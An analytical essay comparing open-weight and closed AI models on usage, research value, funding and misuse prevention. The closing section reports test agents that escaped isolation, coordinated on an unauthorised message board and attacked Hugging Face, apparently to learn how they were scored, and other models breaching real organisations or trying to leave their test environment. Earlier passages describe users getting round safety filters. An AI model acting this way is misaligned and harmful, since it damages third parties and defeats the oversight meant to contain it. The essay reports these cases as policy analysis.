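In February 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* reported that closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, the best-known marketplace for access to AI models. In a later snapshot, the investor Tunguz found that open models had 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. Open models grew just as fast at Vercel, where they had about 7% of tokens in December 2025. The April and June figures below come from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the September figures from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The July figures and the early spending shares are Vercel's own. The last column divides customers' spending per open token by their spending per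 closed token.

| 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of an open token relative to a closed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | under 34% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | under 11% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 17% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 13% |
| September | 71% | 23% | 12% |

Open models handle most of the traffic while closed models take most of the money, so advocates of open weights and investors in Anthropic can each cite an accurate figure. Tokens measure how much text the models process, and cheap models get the simple, high-volume work. Spending is closer to what customers think the work is worth. In coding, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of July's tokens, while Anthropic collected more than four-fifths of the spending. Those figures are also the best evidence that much innovation happens on closed APIs, since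 coding agents are the first application of AI with a very large market, as Lambert (2026) argued in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*.

Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures don't reflect discounts. Its July shares include only four open-weight companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, and leave out Qwen and Llama. The later figures are comparable with July's only if Vercel included the same companies.

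Country totals need even more care. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported that models worldwide processed 172 trillion tokens in a week of October, 86.7 trillion of them on Chinese models and 19 trillion on American ones. The figures came from a single marketplace, OpenRouter. The two country totals leave 66 trillion tokens unexplained, and the top five Chinese models alone account for 81.8 trillion. The comparison therefore probably covers only the most popular models from each country.

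Surveys of large companies have pointed the other way. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put the open share of enterprise use at 19% in 2024, 13% in mid-2025 and 11% late that year, according to Keenable's machine-compiled collection of published figures. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its series ends before the surge of 2026. The data company Databricks published a figure of 76%, but it counted every organisation that uses open models at all, including those that also use closed ones. A bank that sends 95% of its work to Claude and 5% to Llama would raise Databricks' figure and lower Menlo's.

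Vercel's enterprise customers show a similar split. In June only about one in eight had an open model in production, according to Constellation Research, when open models had 29% of the tokens. Some users of open models are very large, however. Infostart reports that AT&T, which processes 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year. AT&T fine-tunes them on its own data and says they then match or outperform closed models on the jobs it uses them for.

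If customers of Vercel's gateway had moved a tenth of the tokens they used on closed models to open models in July at average prices, total spending would have fallen by about 8%, assuming that the open models did the work equally well and that switching cost nothing. Switching costs and inertia may explain why other companies keep paying more. Frank Nagle, a research scientist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that companies build a whole system around a closed model and that replacing it "may be cheaper" in the long run but costly at first. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that companies tend to find a model that is good enough for a task and then leave it in place.

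Mozilla's survey of developers, run with the research firm SlashData, supports Nagle. Of those surveyed, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaints were about computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. Mozilla has an interest in concluding that better tools would fix these problems, but the ranking was similar in most regions, and the top complaint is inconvenient for Mozilla because open weights are supposed to reduce costs.

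Marketplaces and surveys both miss a lot of usage. Marketplaces undercount open models because a hospital that runs a model on its own server, for example, sends nothing through OpenRouter. They also undercount closed models, because many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Clubic pointed out that marketplaces also attract developers who switch often.

Download counts include users like the hospital, and they are good evidence of which models developers try. A study summarised by disktnk (2025), a Japanese blog, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of about 851,000 models, using weekly data from June 2020 to August 2025. It found that the share of American companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI fell sharply in 2025, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's rose. These figures have the same weakness as Llama's download counts, and a single download can serve a million customers.

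None of these trends shows that publishing the weights caused the growth. Customers may have chosen DeepSeek because it was cheap, and a closed DeepSeek at the same price might have grown as fast. After Moonshot released K3, its traffic on Vercel's gateway more than quadrupled within the month, while use of older Kimi models fell only slightly. K3 therefore didn't just replace older Kimi models, but it may have replaced other companies' models.

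The suspension of Fable 5 in June is more useful evidence, because the government removed the model for reasons unrelated to its price or quality. When the model came back on 1 July, daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. So most of its former users had found something else within three weeks. Vercel didn't report how many went to open models, the figure needed to test the letter's claim about escaping dependence on one supplier.

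### Research

The evidence on research is better, partly because papers describe their methods. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a model without using it. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from papers that compared several. The single-family papers are better evidence of what researchers prefer, because the researchers picked one tool for a job. In 2026, 44% of these papers used an open family, and GPT's share had fallen to 44.2%, from 80.9% in 2023. Among the papers that compared several families, 87.2% included an open one, but this is weaker evidence of preference because a comparison would look incomplete without Qwen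 or Llama.

The growth came mostly from Chinese models. Among papers that used a single model family, Qwen made up half of the open choices, while Llama and Mistral lost ground from 2025 to 2026. After adjusting for factors such as research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open models, the figures were 15% and 18.5%. About 28% of papers with no visible link to China therefore used an open model, well below the headline figure.

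Dunivin concludes that the trend isn't a general turn towards open science. Availability probably explains some of it, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and a downloaded model needs no foreign account. The 44% figure overstates how much research needed the weights, because Dunivin classified models by family. A scientist who used one of Alibaba's closed Qwen models through its API would count as an open-weight user.

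CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied what researchers did with open models by reading more than 250 papers that needed the weights and more than 130 that used closed models. It sorted the work into eight kinds. Five are impossible without weights, including training a model further to expand its general knowledge, compressing it, merging it with another model, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, usually need weights because APIs offer only limited versions. Only prompting, which means sending a model inputs and studying its answers, works equally well on both, and it made up almost all of the research on closed models.

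This is the strongest evidence of cause and effect for any of the four claims. A study that compresses a model can't be done without the weights, so no comparison group is necessary. CSET's sample can't show how common such work is, because CSET selected papers that needed weights. Nobody knows what those scientists would have done without them, though they might have trained their own small models at greater cost.

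Dunivin's study is itself a small example. To sort millions of passages, Dunivin fine-tuned SciBERT, an open language model for scientific text, on examples that DeepSeek's V4 Flash had labelled. Using a service that answers prompts would have cost much more per passage. Other uses would be hard to build on an API. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

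### Progress at the frontier

It is much harder to show that open weights make the best models improve faster. Lambert, one of the best-known advocates of open models, doesn't expect them ever to catch up with closed ones, according to Turing Post. He thinks their value lies in exploration that companies can't easily support, and calls them the engine of the next ten years of AI research.

That research could plausibly reach the frontier. Any closed developer can use DeepSeek's published memory-saving design, and Meta drew on rivals' open models to train its closed Muse Spark. But closed developers seldom publish their methods, so outsiders usually can't tell which ideas they borrowed. Economists would ideally compare this world with one in which nobody published weights, but no country or field comes close to providing that comparison. Open and closed models have both improved quickly since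 2023, but that is only a correlation.

Open models also benefit from closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Better engineering could explain the difference in computation, and so could the fact that a follower knows what works and doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are right, some of the saving came from training on Claude's answers. Unless better engineering explains the whole difference, open models would improve more slowly if the best closed models stopped improving.

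### Who pays for training

Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, supports open models and calls them a lifeline for academic research, including his own. But in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) he argues that they differ from open source software because programmers can donate their time to Linux, while training a model requires hardware and electricity that somebody must buy. If the claims about distillation hold, he adds, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". He suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports some of the labs, although he admits that outsiders can't measure the subsidy.

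Companies that sell something else AI customers need can also pay for open models. Nvidia, which sells chips, is the clearest example. In March it assembled a coalition of eight laboratories, including Mistral and Perplexity, to build frontier-grade open models, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*. Nvidia wants many customers, because a few giant ones could design their own chips. This funding depends on the sponsor's strategy staying the same. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models, even though Nvidia's financial reasons for supporting them remain. Public money is another possible source. Mozilla cites a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, although a national model can be worth having without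 matching the frontier.

Developers can also charge for access to their own open models, and Vercel's figures suggest that this is starting to work. Most of the growth in open models' share of spending in July went to Moonshot and Zhipu, whose newest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Customers paid because the models could do work that had previously gone to closed ones. But high prices also attract rival hosts, a problem Mistral addressed with its licence for Large 4. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) links the future capability gap between open and closed models to who funds and builds the open ones. The more an open model costs to train, the more its maker needs either a sponsor or some of the control over prices that open weights were supposed to take away.

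## Do closed models prevent more misuse? The evidence

When a developer keeps its weights private, the public loses the research and much of the price competition that open weights make possible. The public benefits from this only if the developer's control over access prevents harm.

Whether closed models prevent more misuse depends on whether the provider notices customers who misuse its model, whether those customers can switch to an equally good one, whether safeguards on published weights last, and whether the model is capable of serious harm. If the safeguards lasted, a developer could publish the weights and keep the protection. Suppose 100 criminals each try to use a closed model for one crime, and the provider stops 60 of them. If 45 of the 60 can do the same job with a free model, the provider has prevented 15 crimes. If the other 15 could have managed with ordinary tools, it has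 prevented none.

### What the providers catch

Providers do catch some people who misuse their models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and efforts by authoritarian governments to control their populations. Google says it found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and believes the attacker developed it with AI. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented a wide-scale attack. But its threat researchers also learn from investigating break-ins, so the case doesn't show that monitoring Gemini's users would have been enough to find the exploit.

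Anthropic has published the most detail. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic sees this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous, but it could also mean that the company got better at finding serious attackers. The analysis covers only accounts with enough detail to assess, which may favour elaborate attacks.

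The best evidence for API controls in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the case of a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that look for dangerous requests, blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest. Anthropic estimated that these models gave mainly clerical help, and it doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm. Still, the filters limited the help even before Anthropic discovered the account, and nobody can enforce such filters on a downloaded model.

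Closed access worked less well in other cases. One politically motivated hacker attacked European parties and media organisations for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which hid the hacker's traffic among theirs. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and changed the software so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' models.

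These reports don't show what share of misuse the providers catch. The published figures are consistent with Anthropic having banned nine in ten of the hackers using Claude or only one in fifty. The people it missed were probably more careful than the ones it caught. One user in the 2026 report, for example, had disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated people, while others ask for help that looks harmless. A provider could estimate this share better by paying testers to misuse its service under cover and counting how many it caught.

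Providers also choose which cases to publish, and each success they report helps them promote API access. Anthropic's account is more credible because it includes embarrassing failures. In one, Claude refused a request from a user linked to a Chinese police academy, but when the user asked again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

Misuse of open weights leaves no comparable record, because no provider can see what people do with downloaded copies. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs language models on local computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. If the consultant had also used an open model to write the code, no provider would have noticed.

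### Where a banned user can go

Many banned users already have other models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use several models, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives a Chinese influence operator as another example. How much a ban limits them therefore depends on how good their best remaining model is.

Two government bodies have measured this for Chinese open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and CAISI (2026) published the results in May. It followed in July with an *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), using the name that Zhipu now trades under. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking skills of both models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

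| Open model | Tester and test | Closed model at about the same level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects combined | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |

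CAISI uses each model's right and wrong answers to estimate an ability θ for the model and a difficulty δ for each question. A model solves a question with probability 1/(1+e^(δ−θ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them were private.

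UK AISI's cyber figures come from 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, both open models.

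A lag of a few months matters more in hacking than it once did. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the best closed model can manage tasks between 36% and 55% as long. That gap might greatly hinder somebody planning a long intrusion, but it wouldn't affect somebody who wants phishing emails.

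Kimi K3 shows how much capability attackers could lose by using an open model instead of the best closed ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 did complete The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, but the difference on the hardest tasks was too large for that to explain.

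In July, attackers without access to the best closed models lacked an ability that no open model offered. The closed models' lead may have lasted only about five months, from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April to the September report about Zhipu's newest open model. UK AISI calls this gap "preparation time" because defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools.

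The lag between closed and open models is short partly because several Chinese developers publish their best models, so a company that withholds a model no better than theirs prevents little misuse. A rule that stopped every developer from publishing would prevent more, but it would have to be enforced in both the United States and China, and it is unclear whether any government could do that.

### Safeguards after the weights are out

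GLM-5.2 had better protection against misuse than earlier Chinese models, but that protection had large gaps. It refused most of the 30 requests CAISI sent with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. But it never refused in ten longer tasks where CAISI asked for working exploits without saying that the purpose was criminal. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the comparison.

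CAISI tested only what a user could get by prompting, so its results are a lower limit on how far people who run the model themselves could misuse it. UK AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" once someone has the weights, and the thousands of modified models on Hugging Face support that.

Developers hope to do better by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker would have to find it and teach it to the model. The results for gpt-oss and Muse Spark were discouraging, but their data was only partially filtered, so they don't show what a much stricter filter would do.

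Even then, filtering probably has limits. Anthropic found in its own research that training on a stronger model's answers could help a model reach dangerous biology and cyber capabilities even when few of the answers concerned those subjects. Anthropic has an interest in that result, because it campaigns against distillation. If the result holds, though, some of the danger comes from general reasoning, which no developer wants to filter out. Hacking is especially hard to filter because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Filtering may suit biology better, since most users don't need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses.

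The modular training that Amodei mentioned in July might work better. If the dangerous knowledge ended up in one module, a developer could publish the rest. Any such method would have to hold up for years against improving tools, and the developer couldn't fix it after release.

### How dangerous the capabilities are

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models first matched its experts on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and now score up to 60% higher. OpenAI's written tests of gpt-oss and its brief claim about GPT-4 couldn't establish whether this knowledge helps someone do the practical work.

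A randomised trial of 153 novices, reported in 2026, tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped them work in a biology laboratory. The models made no significant difference on the trial's main measure.

The result is somewhat reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out an effect that matters. If 5% of novices succeeded without help and a model doubled that rate, two groups of about 76 people would produce around four and eight successes, and chance alone could easily cause a difference of that size. Among thousands of people with bad intentions, the same doubling would be serious. The models tested are also about a year and a half old now, and the participants were novices, whereas a trained scientist might get more from a model.

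The users in Anthropic's biology cases are trained scientists. One drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the project aimed to understand how to weaken a virus. Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably identify intent in research like this and that only vetted users should get the strongest biology models. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says these cases aren't evidence that a biological threat is imminent, but they do show that state-backed laboratories will evade bans to use American models.

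The danger is better established in hacking. In one of Anthropic's cases, an affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, a Russian espionage group set up agents that checked whether security software had detected its malware and rewrote the malware until it got through. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Groups like these were breaking into computers before they had AI, and the judgement of how much Claude helped them is Anthropic's own. But Anthropic's description of faster attacks by fewer people is plausible and matches the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes attackers using generative models on an industrial scale.

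The hackers whom Anthropic caught had used versions of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and none had used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. GLM-5.2, which is free to download, matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short tasks, so a similar group could probably do much of the same work with it today. Keeping the newest models closed may prevent new kinds of attack, but it does little to stop the kind that Anthropic has already documented.

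### Attack and defence

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders gain more than attackers do. Their favourite example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, after which the company used open models to patch its systems. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the flexibility of these models also helped Hugging Face work out what was happening, although it wrongly names Claude as the attacker. Hugging Face did need a model that would not refuse security work, but one company's experience can't show which side gains more overall.

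Closed models help defenders too. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep in its own security work. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected defenders early access to its most powerful tools, and it has announced that it is extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A developer can give defenders a head start with a closed model, but not if it publishes the weights to everyone on the same day. However, the developer chooses which defenders get early access. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is unlikely to be among the first chosen, and open weights would serve them better.

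A head start helps defenders only if they repair flaws before attackers catch up. If a closed model finds a flaw in April and open models can exploit it by September, a company that installs the repair in June is protected and one that takes a year is not. Attackers also adapt faster now. Security companies used to slow down a group like the Russian one by publishing a way to recognise its malware, which forced the group to write something new, but now its AI agents do that work. Researchers could test the competing claims by measuring how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, and how quickly companies repair them, before and after the release of a strong open model.

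Computer security at least gives defenders something to do with the model, which is why Amodei's doubts about wide access were strongest in biology.

### When the developer's own agents break out

AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents were the likely cause. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

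Other developers had similar failures. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of Meta's models hacked another company shortly before Zuckerberg published his August essay. Chan and Ortutay reported that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked why anyone should expect Meta or its rivals to control something far more intelligent.

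These are serious failures by companies that ask the public to trust them with the most capable models, but they are weak evidence about customer misuse because no customer was involved. The agents at Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own test, so there was no account to close. The test's isolation failed, and so did OpenAI's supervision of it.

The same thing could happen to a developer that publishes its weights, since it also has to train and test its models before release. Mistral's Large 4 tried to get out of its testing environment. Publication then adds places where an accident could happen, because anyone with enough GPUs can set up hundreds of agents, with or without proper isolation. METR could reconstruct what 1,200 agents had written to one another because the agents had run under OpenAI's control. If a user had run them on rented computers from downloaded weights, investigators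 might have had little more than the victim's records.

The incidents do weaken the case for closed models in one respect. The benefits of API access depend on the weights staying private, and a company that takes days to notice its own agents attacking someone else may also be slow to notice the theft of its weights, a danger Zuckerberg raised in 2024. The thief could run the model without the provider's filters, and defenders who rely on the provider's head start might not know it had ended.
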